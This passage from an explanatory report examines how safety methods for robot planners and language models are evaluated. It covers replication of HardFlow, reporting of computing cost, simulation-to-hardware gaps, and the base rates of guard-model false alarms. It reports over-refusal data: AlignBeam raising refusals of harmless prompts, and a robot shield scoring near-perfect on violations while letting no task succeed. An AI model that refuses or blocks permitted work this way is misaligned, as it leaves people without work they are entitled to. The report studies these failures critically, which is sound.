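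In other ways the comparison was generous to the competing methods. Li and colleagues also tested each projection method with gradient guidance added, so that it could reduce the objective as HardFlow does. For photo editing, they used the full pipeline of a competing method, OC-Flow, including its image model. OC-Flow scored slightly higher than HardFlow on matching the text prompt, but nearly all its edits exceeded the limit on image difference.

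### What outsiders have done with HardFlow

As of October 2026, HardFlow's code does not appear to be public. Neither the paper by Li and colleagues nor its page on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, links to any code, and a web search found no repository. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the experiments, but they could rebuild much of the work because the robot datasets are public, the solver is open source and ran with its default settings, and the face-editing model came from another group.

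One later paper, *ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026), does run HardFlow, comparing it with a competing method that also steers a flow-matching model toward a constraint on the final sample. ConicFlow's method plans several sampling steps ahead instead of one, and it puts more weight on a constraint for as long as the planned sample violates it. The paper compares the two methods on image editing with a version of FLUX, which Li and colleagues did not test.

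The constraint used PickScore, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an image for a given prompt. If r is the score and x₀ now stands for the image generated without steering, the edited image x had to satisfy

h(x) = k · r(x₀) − r(x) ≤ 0,

with k between 1.1 and 1.5. As k rose, HardFlow met the constraint less often, while ConicFlow stayed close to 100%. ConicFlow also needed much less steering, up to 20 times less by the squared size of the control. At high values of k, HardFlow's images showed visible noise and artifacts.

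ConicFlow's success means that nearly all these problems had a solution. HardFlow's proof guarantees a permitted output whenever its solver finds a solution, so in the failed cases the search must have stopped too early or gone wrong. Li and colleagues' own photo edits used 40 gradient steps per sampling step, and a harder constraint on a much larger model may need more. HardFlow may therefore still be able to meet such constraints, but its perfect record on celebrity portraits doesn't automatically carry over to a large image generator.

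A competitor's baseline run is only a partial replication. Khalafi and colleagues chose tasks to answer questions about their own method, and they had more reason to tune ConicFlow than HardFlow. They did not repeat the arm, maze or fluid experiments, so their work neither supports nor weakens those results. Some of their comparisons are also small. Without constraints, ConicFlow improved PickScore by 6.2 on average and HardFlow by 1.7, but each average covers only four combinations of prompt and random seed. Measured with CLIP, ConicFlow gained 0.130 and HardFlow 0.118, with overlapping margins of error.

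The ConicFlow paper's most persuasive finding about HardFlow is a favorable one that competitors had no reason to exaggerate. In a two-dimensional test with a target far from the training data, HardFlow did about as well as a version of ConicFlow that planned four steps ahead. ConicFlow beat HardFlow throughout only when it planned eight steps ahead.

The paper also shows how a comparison can spread without being independently repeated. Khalafi and colleagues left out projection methods, noting that HardFlow had already been shown to outperform them, but the evidence for that is Li and colleagues' own comparison.

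Other groups have chosen different baselines. *PolyFlow* (2026), which covers robot planning and control, compares its method with SafeFlow, three variants of SafeDiffuser and two others, but not with HardFlow. *MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with five others for restoring damaged images, none of them HardFlow. Other papers may include HardFlow, but no outside test of its robot or fluid results has been found. The only outside comparison found covers images and a toy problem, and was done by the developers of a competing method.

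### Is replication worth the trouble?

Researchers often object that replication is slow and earns little credit. By the time an independent team has rebuilt a method, its developers may have moved on to a new version. The steering studies did earn their researchers some credit. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, accepted Tan and colleagues' paper, and Braun earned a master's degree for similar work. But both projects added new questions, and a plain rerun that confirmed the original numbers would have been harder to publish.

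The computing often takes little time. Based on the times Li and colleagues report, sampling 50 trips with each of the ten methods in the main arm comparison would take less than an hour in total. Adding the maze and fluid tasks brings the total to a little over three hours, and the 4,000 photo edits would take about five and a half days on one graphics card. Training the base models and running the simulations would add to this. Still, replicating HardFlow would mostly take the working time of whoever rebuilt it, and releasing the code would save much of that time.

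Some checks cost less than a full replication:

- **Artifact review.** Volunteers, usually organized by a conference, check that the authors' code is complete and gives the published numbers. This is reproduction, so it can't reveal an easy choice of tests.
- **Preregistered tests.** Before running an experiment, the authors publish the tasks, the number of trials, the settings of every method and the result that would count as failure. This takes perhaps a day or two and prevents them from choosing the best result afterwards. It doesn't prevent them from choosing a poor measure in advance.
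- **Shared test servers.** Developers submit their methods to an organizer, who runs them all on the same hidden tests. Nobody can tune a rival badly, because every team tunes its own method. The organizer has to limit the number of submissions, or teams will gradually fit their methods to the hidden tests, and has to replace the tests from time to time.

The early steering papers would probably have passed artifact review, because their averages were correct. Preregistration wouldn't have helped either if the plan had named only the average. Tan and colleagues found the problem because they looked at individual inputs and changed the prompts, which took people who were asking different questions from the developers. Artifact review and preregistration are still worth having, since they remove simple errors and leave outsiders more time for investigations like Tan's.

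For HardFlow, a shared test could settle the argument about projection with moderate effort. The developers of each method would tune it on the same practice layouts for the robot arm, with the same limit on computing time. A third party would then run every method on layouts that no developer had seen and publish all the results, including solver failures. If HardFlow still avoided every obstacle while well-tuned projection methods did not, its advantage would no longer depend on how Li and colleagues set up the comparison.

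## How to report computational cost

On the robot arm, HardFlow took 0.190 seconds on average to produce a plan, and the base model alone took 0.060. Li and colleagues call this "only mild computational overhead". In the same paper's maze task, HardFlow took 4.09 seconds and the base model 0.082. How fast HardFlow looks depends on the task and on what it is compared with.

### Compared with what

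The simplest measure of overhead is the ratio

R = (time with the method) / (time without it),

with the same hardware and the same inputs in both cases. Li and colleagues ran everything on one desktop with an Intel Core Ultra 9 285K processor and an RTX 5090 graphics card.

| Task | Base model alone | HardFlow | Ratio | Competing methods slower than HardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.060 s | 0.190 s | 3.2 | 7 of 8 |
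| Maze | 0.082 s | 4.09 s | 50 | 7 of 8 |
| Fluid equation | 0.162 s | 8.3 s | 51 | 4 of 8 |
| Photo editing | not timed | 51.3 s | unknown | 3 of 3 |

MIT says HardFlow's computing time is comparable to or lower than that of most competing methods. The paper says something similar about the maze, and the last column broadly supports the claim. That column helps someone who has already decided to enforce hard constraints and is choosing a method. An engineer who already runs the base model and wants to know whether the machine can also handle a safety method needs the ratio.

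Speed comparisons between safety methods mean little unless the methods are about equally safe. On the fluid equation, four methods ran faster than HardFlow, but they broke the limits in 36% to 100% of trials. The fastest, relaxed projection, took 0.20 seconds and broke them in every trial. Among the methods that never broke the limits, HardFlow had the shortest average time, at 8.3 seconds against 8.9 for late projection, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

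Photo editing has no runtime ratio between HardFlow and the base model because the base model would return the original picture. Li and colleagues could still have timed HardFlow without the limit on image difference, to separate the time added by the safety constraint from the time taken by editing.

### Where the time goes

By a rough calculation, the ratio jumps from 3 to 50 mainly because of solver time. HardFlow imposes the constraint in the last five of its ten sampling steps, and each of those steps needs about one extra call to the neural network, so a plan takes roughly 15 calls, compared with 10 for the base model. If the base model spends all its time on network calls, HardFlow's calls take about 0.09 seconds on the arm. The other 0.10 seconds go to five solver runs, or 20 milliseconds each. By the same reasoning, a solver run takes about 0.8 seconds in the maze and 1.6 seconds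 for the fluid equation.

The ratios probably differ mainly because the problems differ in size. A plan for the arm contains 96 numbers, a plan for the maze contains 2,304, and a fluid sample contains 2,560. Plans longer than the arm's 16 steps will therefore probably have a ratio above 3.2.

The ratio also depends on the hardware, because the network runs on the graphics card while IPOPT, the solver, normally runs on the processor. If a robot's onboard computer runs the network five times as slowly as the desktop and the solver twice as slowly, the base model needs 0.30 seconds per plan and HardFlow about 0.65. The ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.2, even though every plan takes more than three times as long as on the desktop. Papers should therefore report the actual times and the hardware along with the ratio.

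Developers can also shrink the ratio by timing more of the system. If cameras and other software take half a second per planning cycle, the arm's full cycle lasts 0.56 seconds without HardFlow and 0.69 seconds with it, a ratio of 1.2. That ratio is correct and may be more useful, but only if the report states when timing starts and stops.

### Deadlines

A simulator can pause while the planner computes, but people on a factory floor keep moving. A co-worker walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 27 centimeters in 0.19 seconds and nearly 6 meters in 4.09 seconds. Robot planners therefore have to meet deadlines, and a late plan may be as bad as an unsafe one.

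Li and colleagues report only the mean and standard deviation of each computing time. For the arm, these are 0.190 and 0.023 seconds. If the deadline were 0.25 seconds and the times followed a normal distribution, about 0.5% of plans would miss it. But the mean and standard deviation would be the same if 99% of plans took 0.188 seconds and 1% took 0.42 seconds. With about seven plans per trip, 7% of trips would then include a late plan.

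Without any assumption about the distribution, the share of plans that take at least k standard deviations longer than the mean is at most

1/(1 + k²).

The deadline is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the published figures are consistent with anywhere from zero to 13% of plans being late.

The slow cases are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A solver tends to need more iterations on harder problems, and for a robot the hard problems may be the ones where it is close to an obstacle and has few safe ways out. The delays would then come when a late response is most dangerous.

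Authors should therefore publish percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time that 99% of runs do not exceed. Estimating high percentiles takes many timed runs. Testers need 299 independent runs to be 95% sure that the slowest is at least as slow as the true 99th percentile, by the same calculation used for failure rates. The arm experiment produced about 350 plans, which would be just enough if they were independent. The maze experiment's 50 plans are enough only for the 94th percentile.

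The arm also needs a fallback for when the solver misses its deadline. It carries out only eight steps of each 16-step plan before replanning, so it could continue with the remaining eight if the next plan is late. This is safe as long as the obstacles haven't moved and the arm has kept to its plan. After those eight steps, it would have to stop.

Li and colleagues report neither a time limit for the solver nor how many plans would have missed one. They measured HardFlow's perfect safety rate without a limit, so it applies to a robot that can wait as long as the solver needs. A convincing test would enforce a deadline, let the fallback take over when the solver misses it, and count the collisions.

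### Delays and traffic in language models

Fonseca and colleagues report that SafeNudge, which inserts a hidden sentence when an answer looks unsafe, raised the average time per token on jailbreak prompts from 0.223 to 0.295, a ratio of 1.32. The table gives no unit. The ratio is the same in any unit, but a buyer can't tell how long users would wait. If the unit is seconds, the base model needed almost a minute for a 250-token answer, which would be very slow for a model with 8 billion parameters on the A100 graphics card they used. If it is milliseconds, the model wrote about 4,500 tokens per second, which is far too fast for one answer at a time.

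On ordinary instructions, the ratio was 1.20. SafeNudge adds time even when nothing is wrong, because its classifier checks the answer throughout generation. Most requests to most chatbots are harmless, so 1.20 is the better guide to an operator's costs. The abstract of the conference version, *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), describes the added latency as "minimal".

Even a 20% overhead can matter on a busy server. Suppose requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and one machine handles them one at a time, taking s seconds on average. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to answer is

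T = s / (1 − λs).

When each request takes s = 1 second to process and λ = 0.7 requests arrive per second, the average response time T is 3.3 seconds. A safety method that raises s to 1.2 seconds raises T to 7.5 seconds, because the machine is now busy 84% of the time and the queue grows. The operator can restore the original response time by adding machines, at extra cost. Reports should therefore give throughput, the number of requests handled per second, at a stated level of traffic.

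Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam for specialist models that lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them for fields such as medicine or finance. A small, safety-trained model, the anchor, helps to choose the first few tokens of the answer. At each of these positions, the program mixes the two models' probabilities for a token as

α · p(anchor) + (1 − α) · p(specialist),

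with α = 0.5 by default. By default it starts three answers this way. The specialist finishes all three alone, and a third model picks the safest. Across five models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

With three answers, AlignBeam took about five times as long as the base model. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds per answer. A budget mode with one answer and no judge takes about twice as long as the base model, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that it keeps about 80% of the safety gain. The published table gives a ratio of 6.61 for the math model, but the times it lists, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, give 4.6. The ratio of 6.51 for the finance model matches its listed times, but Chawla and colleagues partly reconstructed those times from other measurements.

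Reports on chatbots should give the time to the first token separately from the time per token, because the average doesn't show how long users wait for the first word. An ordinary chatbot can show its first words almost at once and write the rest while the user reads. By default, AlignBeam can't show anything until it has finished and judged all three answers, so the wait for the first word grows from a fraction of a second to about 17 seconds.

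Chawla and colleagues argue that AlignBeam's default is no slower than other defenses, including filters based on Llama Guard, which they found took 3.9 to 6.0 times as long as the base model. But they ran those filters in the same three-answer setup. A filter that checks the user's prompt normally needs one pass of the classifier and one answer, so its usual overhead should be much smaller. Even a fixed opening phrase, which adds only a few tokens, took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the base model. Either that phrase led to longer answers or the test setup accounts for much of the delay. Using the same setup for every method can inflate the measured overhead of simple methods by including work they don't need.

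### When overhead shrinks with batching

Language-model servers usually process several requests together, in a batch, because the graphics card would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how batching affects the overhead of its method. At each token, the method takes up to 100 small optimization steps to find a change to the model's internal state that a learned score rates as safer. It restricts these changes to directions that ordinary, harmless prompts use little. The times below are for 1,000 answers from Qwen-7B.

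| | One answer at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| DNAlign | 123.7 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the overhead becomes manageable with larger batches. That is a fair reading for an operator with heavy traffic, but a user still has to wait for the whole batch. DNAlign takes about 7.4 seconds for a single answer and about 7.5 for a batch of ten, while the base model takes 3.1 and 6.3 seconds. Batching therefore reduces DNAlign's computing time per answer but doesn't make answers arrive sooner, and DNAlign's overhead relative to the base model shrinks partly because the base model takes longer on a batch.

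DNAlign adds 4.4 seconds to a single answer but only 1.1 seconds to a batch of ten. Good batching might let the graphics card do the extra work for ten answers in the time it needs for one, but it is hard to see how it could take only a quarter of that time. Dang and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to better batch processing and don't name the card. The ratio of 1.2 is best treated as provisional until someone repeats the measurement.

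Delay can be an even poorer measure of computing cost when a method generates answers in parallel. Best-of-N, a common baseline, generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Lin and Zhang (2026) ran it with N = 64 in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. A provider with enough graphics cards could generate all 64 answers at once with little added delay, but it would still pay for the computing time used by all 64.

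### Memory, energy and one-time costs

An add-on that needs a second model may not fit on the graphics card that runs the first. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter specialist takes 16 gigabytes. AlignBeam's anchor adds 6 gigabytes, and its judge, also a 3-billion-parameter model, adds 6 more if the program loads it separately. The total of 28 gigabytes fits on the 96-gigabyte card that Chawla and colleagues used, but not on a 24-gigabyte card that could run the specialist alone. Lin and Zhang pair an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward model of the same size, which doubles the memory for parameters. DNAlign's projection matrix takes only about 34 megabytes. A report should give the peak memory with and without the method, since exceeding a card's memory even slightly can force the operator to buy a larger one.

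Energy is average power multiplied by time, so it doesn't have to rise in proportion to time if average power changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that HardFlow's desktop draws 600 watts while the graphics card is working and 250 watts while only the solver runs. A maze plan would then take about 49 joules with the base model and 1,070 with HardFlow, which is 22 times as much energy for 50 times as much time. A meter at the wall socket would give the real power figures. For a battery-powered robot, energy per plan may matter more than the price of the electricity.

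Some computation takes place before the first query. Dang and colleagues trained a scoring function on human preference data, using ratings from a 13-billion-parameter reward model. They also ran 20,000 neutral prompts through the language model to build the projection matrix. They chose 20,000 after testing other sizes, because the error fell from 2.9 with 3,000 prompts to about 0.009 with 20,000. The total should include the computation used for those tests. As with SafeNudge's classifier, a customer who changes the base model will probably have to rebuild both components. Developers should report all this computation in hours on named hardware, and separate what is needed only once from what each new base model or new rule adds.

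### Lost usefulness

A fast method can still make the base model less useful. Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, and for a version of the model without safety training it fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They describe this as a loss of about 5%, but the first drop is 6 percentage points, or about a tenth of the original score. That is about 16 of the 260 tasks, which would be only 1.4 standard errors if the two runs were independent. Comparing the answers task by task would show more clearly how much of the drop is real.

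Part of the loss comes from needless interventions, in which the method changes an answer that was already safe. In cross-validation, SafeNudge's classifier caught 87.6% of the jailbroken answers, and 88.2% of its alarms were correct. Since one third of the answers in its data were jailbroken, it raised a false alarm on about 6% of safe answers. At that rate, on a service where only one answer in 1,000 is jailbroken, more than 98% of the alarms would be false. In use, the false alarm rate on safe answers may be lower, because a third of the data consisted of harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, or higher, because the classifier checks each answer many times. Developers should therefore measure needless interventions on ordinary traffic, where safe answers vastly outnumber unsafe ones.

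AlignBeam made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. The model's refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and from 10% to 26% on another benign set. On XSTest it rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, but that figure probably overstates the increase in mistaken refusals. Chawla and colleagues give the size of their set as 450, which matches the full XSTest of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them, so many of the extra refusals may have been correct.

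The evidence that AlignBeam preserves accuracy is weaker than it looks. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on a math test and on MedQA, a medical exam. But these results come from the one-answer mode, with a more permissive prompt for the anchor, whereas the main safety results come from the three-answer mode, so a customer can't count on getting both from the same configuration. Papers should report safety, speed and usefulness from the same settings. The medical model also scored only 13.1% on MedQA before AlignBeam was applied, which is worse than random guessing on a multiple-choice exam with four or five options, so it had little accuracy to lose.

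Some methods also make a model more useful. In Lin and Zhang's tests, the extra computing used to choose the best of 64 answers cut the success rate of attacks from 54.0% to 34.3% and refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 6.0% to 0.4%. HardFlow also makes up for some of its planning time by finding plans with fewer steps. Its safe trips on the arm averaged 52.5 steps, compared with 67 for late projection. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, the arm would save about 1.5 seconds of movement, slightly more than HardFlow's total planning time for the trip.

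### When retraining is cheaper

Retraining costs a lot each time a rule changes but adds nothing to the cost of a query, whereas a plug-and-play method adds a little to every query. Let K be the number of constraint changes in some period, C the cost of retraining for one change, and d the extra cost per query with the method. Retraining then costs K × C, and the method costs N × d for N queries. The two are equal when

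N = K × C / d.

If the service handles fewer queries than this, the plug-and-play method is cheaper.

Suppose retraining costs $50,000 and the plug-and-play method adds $0.002 per query. The two options cost the same at 25 million queries per rule change. A company with a million queries a day would reach that number in 25 days, so the plug-and-play method would be cheaper if the company's rules change more often than that, and retraining would be cheaper if they change less often. A hospital with 1,000 queries a day would take about 68 years to reach it.

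The extra cost d depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. Suppose a graphics card costs $2 an hour and retraining still costs $50,000. Without batching, DNAlign adds 4.4 seconds per answer, which puts the break-even point at about 21 million queries. In batches of ten, it adds 0.11 seconds per answer, and the break-even point rises to almost 800 million. For AlignBeam's default mode with Llama-3.1-8B, it would be under 7 million.

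Add-ons that need training have costs of their own. If A is the one-time cost of the add-on and c the cost of adapting it to each new rule, the formula becomes

N = (K × (C − c) − A) / d.

Lost usefulness can go into d. If the method refuses an extra 1% of harmless requests, and each such refusal costs the company $0.10 in support or lost business, d rises from $0.002 to $0.003. The break-even point in the first example then falls from 25 million queries to about 17 million.

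This comparison assumes that the retrained model would be equally safe. A model that has learned a constraint during training may still break it occasionally, so for a hard constraint the operator might need both retraining and the plug-and-play method, and the computation for both would count. *PolyFlow*, the 2026 paper on robot planning and control, argues for building constraints into the model itself. That approach has a high C but brings d close to zero, which makes most sense when the constraints rarely change. The formula also leaves out time. If retraining would take weeks, a method that can enforce a new rule the same day may be worth using even above the break-even point. A robot can't use a method that makes it miss its deadlines, however little total computation the method needs.

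### A minimum report

Authors can collect most of the figures below while running the experiments that they already need for the safety rate.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Base model | Time without the method, on the same hardware and inputs |
| Overhead | The ratio and the extra seconds, separately for ordinary inputs and for those that trigger the method |
| Latency | Median, 95th and 99th percentiles and slowest run, with the number of runs; for chatbots, time to the first token and time per token |
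| Deadline | The time limit, the share of runs that missed it, what the system did then, and the safety rate with the limit enforced |
| Throughput | Requests per second with and without the method, at a stated batch size and level of traffic |
| Memory and energy | Peak memory and measured energy per output, with and without the method |
| One-time costs | Hours of computing and staff time for the add-on, for each new base model and for each new constraint |
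| Lost usefulness | Task scores, refusals of harmless requests and needless interventions, at the settings that produced the safety rate |
| Conditions | Hardware, software versions, units, length of outputs, and when the clock starts and stops |

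## What deployment evidence adds to benchmark results

Benchmarks test a safety method on inputs researchers chose and equipment they control, while deployment evidence comes from real use. Outside the laboratory, a robot must handle sensor errors, delays, worn parts and moving people, often with a weaker computer than the researchers used. A chatbot's users hold long conversations, connect it to other software and ask about subjects that no test set covers. The provider may also run several safeguards at once and replace the underlying model every few months.

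### What simulated robots leave out

A simulator has the exact position of every object, but a real robot must estimate positions from its sensors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes a navigation system that did not detect glass walls when researchers moved it from simulation to Spot, a four-legged robot. Spot's built-in collision detection didn't react either, so an operator had to end each of those runs before the robot reached the glass. HardFlow's proof would not have helped, because its constraint h covers only obstacles supplied by a person or sensor.

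The Spot robot found its target in 45.5% of runs, compared with 53.9% in simulation. The paper also reports 50.8%, which excludes seven runs that ended in an emergency stop or in an off-limits area. These percentages fit 30 successes in 66 runs, or in 59 after the exclusions. For a safety claim, the runs that ended in an emergency stop are the most important in the data, though excluding all seven may be fair when judging navigation.

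Safety filters can fail because of timing even when sensors are perfect. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a simulated car with its exact position and an exact model of its motion. The standard safety filter takes over at the edge of the region from which a collision is unavoidable. Because the computer acts only at fixed intervals, the filter often took over too late, and only 5 to 11 of 100 runs stayed safe, depending on the interval. A filter that allowed for one extra interval kept 67 to 89 runs safe.

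A plan can also meet a constraint at every planned point and break it in between. The robots in *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) predict 16 actions and carry out the first eight, as HardFlow's arm does, and their control system fills in the movement between them. The researchers checked the constraints only at the predicted points because the movement in between might not meet them. Suppose two neighboring points are 10 centimeters apart, and each is exactly 50 centimeters from a thin pole, the required minimum. The middle of the straight line between them is

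√(50² − 5²) ≈ 49.75 centimeters

from the pole, so the arm breaks the limit by 2.5 millimeters even if it follows the line perfectly.

Other problems may not appear in an hour-long trial. According to Grover and colleagues, sensor calibration and clock synchronization get worse over long deployments, and heat forces processors to slow down.

Engineers may also have to change the base model to run it on a weaker computer. Grover and colleagues describe OneDP, which compresses a multi-step diffusion controller into a single step and raises its speed from about 1.5 to more than 60 updates per second. If a flow-matching model were compressed in a similar way, HardFlow could correct each sample only once, at the end. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single correction at the end avoided collisions in only 4% of arm trials. HardFlow's published safety rate would therefore be a poor guide to the safety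 of the compressed version.

### How results change on hardware

*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three robot controllers in matching simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs in each of twelve settings. Task success in simulation predicted success on the physical arm well, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violation rates was only 0.09. The same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the physical arm, but not equally often. In one example, a controller opened a drawer only after knocking over an object.

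With only twelve settings, the 95% interval for the first correlation would run from about 0.70 to 0.97, and for the second from about −0.51 to 0.63, even if the settings were independent. Thirty runs also give an imprecise estimate of a low violation rate, which lowers the correlation even if the true rates agree. The experiment tested ordinary fine-tuned controllers without an added safety method. Still, it does not support using a simulated safety rate to forecast the real one.

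Simulations tend to overestimate task success. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real arm. When matched runs had different outcomes, the simulated run succeeded in 57 cases and the real run in 10.

How far performance falls from simulation to hardware can depend on the sensors. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tested a robot hand on 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. A controller that received the object's position and orientation did about as well as in simulation. One that worked from depth images reached 54% of its goals with a knife and 50% with a wineglass, compared with 90% and 84% in simulation. A learned safety filter helped the depth-image controller less with the wineglass, which the controller already handled badly, than with the other objects. The filter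 reduced drops from 51 to 40 for the wineglass and from 37 to 6 for all the other objects together.

Some safety filters have kept most of their benefit on real robots. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a mobile robot had no collisions in 18 runs with its shield on and a 27.8% collision rate with it off. Errors in the robot's estimate of its position made it miss some goals but didn't affect the shield, which used only a laser scanner that detects obstacles directly. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filtered robot completed all ten obstacle courses, while the best unfiltered planner completed seven. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison. By the zero-failure formula, 18 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 15%, and ten with a rate as high as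 26%.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, measured how closely a real arm followed its filtered commands. A person with a virtual-reality headset controls the robot, and the filter is meant to keep the robot's tool at least 50 millimeters from the switch that the operator has not selected. In 12 rounds with unpowered switches, the tool never touched the wrong one. The commanded position always stayed within the limit, but the arm lagged slightly behind its commands and came as close as 49.04 millimeters. A small extra margin would cover that lag. Both distances are based on a model of the scene built from the robot's head camera, so they don't account for errors in the camera's estimate of where the switch is.

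Simulation can also make a filter look worse than it is. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that simulators often use simplified collision shapes that extend beyond the visible object. Of the recorded collisions, 89% involved real penetration of an object without the filter, compared with only 41% with it, so a plain count of collisions understated the filter's benefit.

### Moving obstacles and shields that get in the way

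HardFlow's robot experiments used stationary obstacles, but hazards such as co-workers and dropped tools can move. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a shield to a pretrained robot model without retraining it. A camera locates the hazard at the start and then tracks it. Across six simulated conditions, five with a moving hazard, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% without the shield to 27.3% with it. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The shield seems to help on hardware too, although 3 of 16 is compatible with a true contact rate anywhere from 4% to 46%.

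The shield's theoretical guarantee assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, acknowledging that the deployed system relaxes all three assumptions. The program updates the hazard's position every five control steps, or about four times a second. At the simulated speed of 50 millimeters per second, the hazard moves 12.5 millimeters between updates, but a person walking at 1.4 meters per second would cover 35 centimeters. If the program finds no permitted movement, it carries out the original command.

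Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to use a shield's corrections to improve a robot model's own behavior. Their system, FailBank, lets the model act while a shield records the changes it would have made to the model's actions. FailBank then uses selected records to train a small add-on to the model, and the model later runs without the shield. This is retraining, and it worked reasonably well with stationary obstacles. For one of the two models they used, average task success rose from 66.0% to 74.5%, and a measure of robot-caused contacts fell by 35.6%.

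The improvement didn't clearly carry over to moving obstacles. Over 36 matched starts in two tasks, the trained version succeeded six times where the original model failed, failed three times where the original succeeded, and had the same outcome 27 times. If the nine changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.51.

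With nine changes, only a split of 8 to 1 or better would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result therefore does not show whether the training helped, did nothing or did slight harm. It also comes from a simulation, concerns task success more than collisions, and applies to the trained model, not to a plug-and-play shield.

The same study has more direct evidence about one such shield, AEGIS. On a harder task, lifting an onion without disturbing nearby bottles, the base model succeeded in 81.3% of runs and caused almost no contact. With AEGIS, it succeeded in only 1.3%, because the shield kept steering the gripper away from the bottles and therefore the onion. In two preliminary trials where the hazard was a stove or a candle, the model that identifies the hazard for AEGIS output "black wine bottle" both times.

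Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that their shield reduced violations by 98% to 100% on five of six simulated tasks. But task success was zero on all six, because the shield discarded the robot's whole action on most steps. They had judged the shield only by violations, so it got a nearly perfect score even though it stopped the robot from completing any task. In a real workplace, people would quickly notice that the robot never finished anything and would probably switch the shield off.

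### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Guard models can lose much of their accuracy on prompts that are not in public datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Accuracy on the new prompts was 6.5 percentage points lower for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 57.2 points lower for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest accuracy overall. The new prompts were also harder because they hid harmful requests in an innocent-looking context. But difficulty is unlikely to explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop, since Granite lost far less accuracy on the same prompts.

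*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme example. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples it had not seen before, it scored 0.000, meaning it correctly flagged none of the harmful prompts.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that runs in production and gets regular updates. Its test sets for six new kinds of threat were built from real traffic. They exclude the examples used to update the guard, and include added harmless cases where the traffic supplied too few. Such tests are closer to real use than public benchmarks are, but they don't show how often the guard's alarms are right, because that depends on the proportion of harmful requests in ordinary traffic.

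### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95 are right, or 0.94%. On a balanced benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same guard would raise 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% would be right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

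πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the guard catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. For half the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%. Showing a rate that low takes more than 30,000 harmless test prompts without a false alarm, and many more if the guard makes even a few mistakes.

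A benchmark with mostly harmful prompts can hide a high rate of false alarms. One test set in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) has 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones. The paper warns that a classifier could flag every prompt and still have an F1 score of 0.985. Its best classifier scored 0.981. That classifier caught 97.5% of the malicious prompts, and 98.7% of its alarms were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. If it had the same error rates on live traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, only about one alarm in 4,200 would be right. Ordinary requests may be easier to recognize as harmless, but a sample of 100 is too small to show this.

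The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If each alarm blocks an answer, nearly 10,000 users out of a million get a needless refusal in the first example. If an alarm only sends the request to a second, more accurate classifier, the system uses some extra computing. A robot loses a few seconds when it brakes for a shadow, but it may be useless if this happens all day.

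### Stages of field evidence

Engineers can collect evidence from real use gradually, starting with stages in which a mistake by the method can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded inputs | Decisions, solver failures and computing time on real inputs, as often as engineers like | Whatever would have happened differently if the method had acted |
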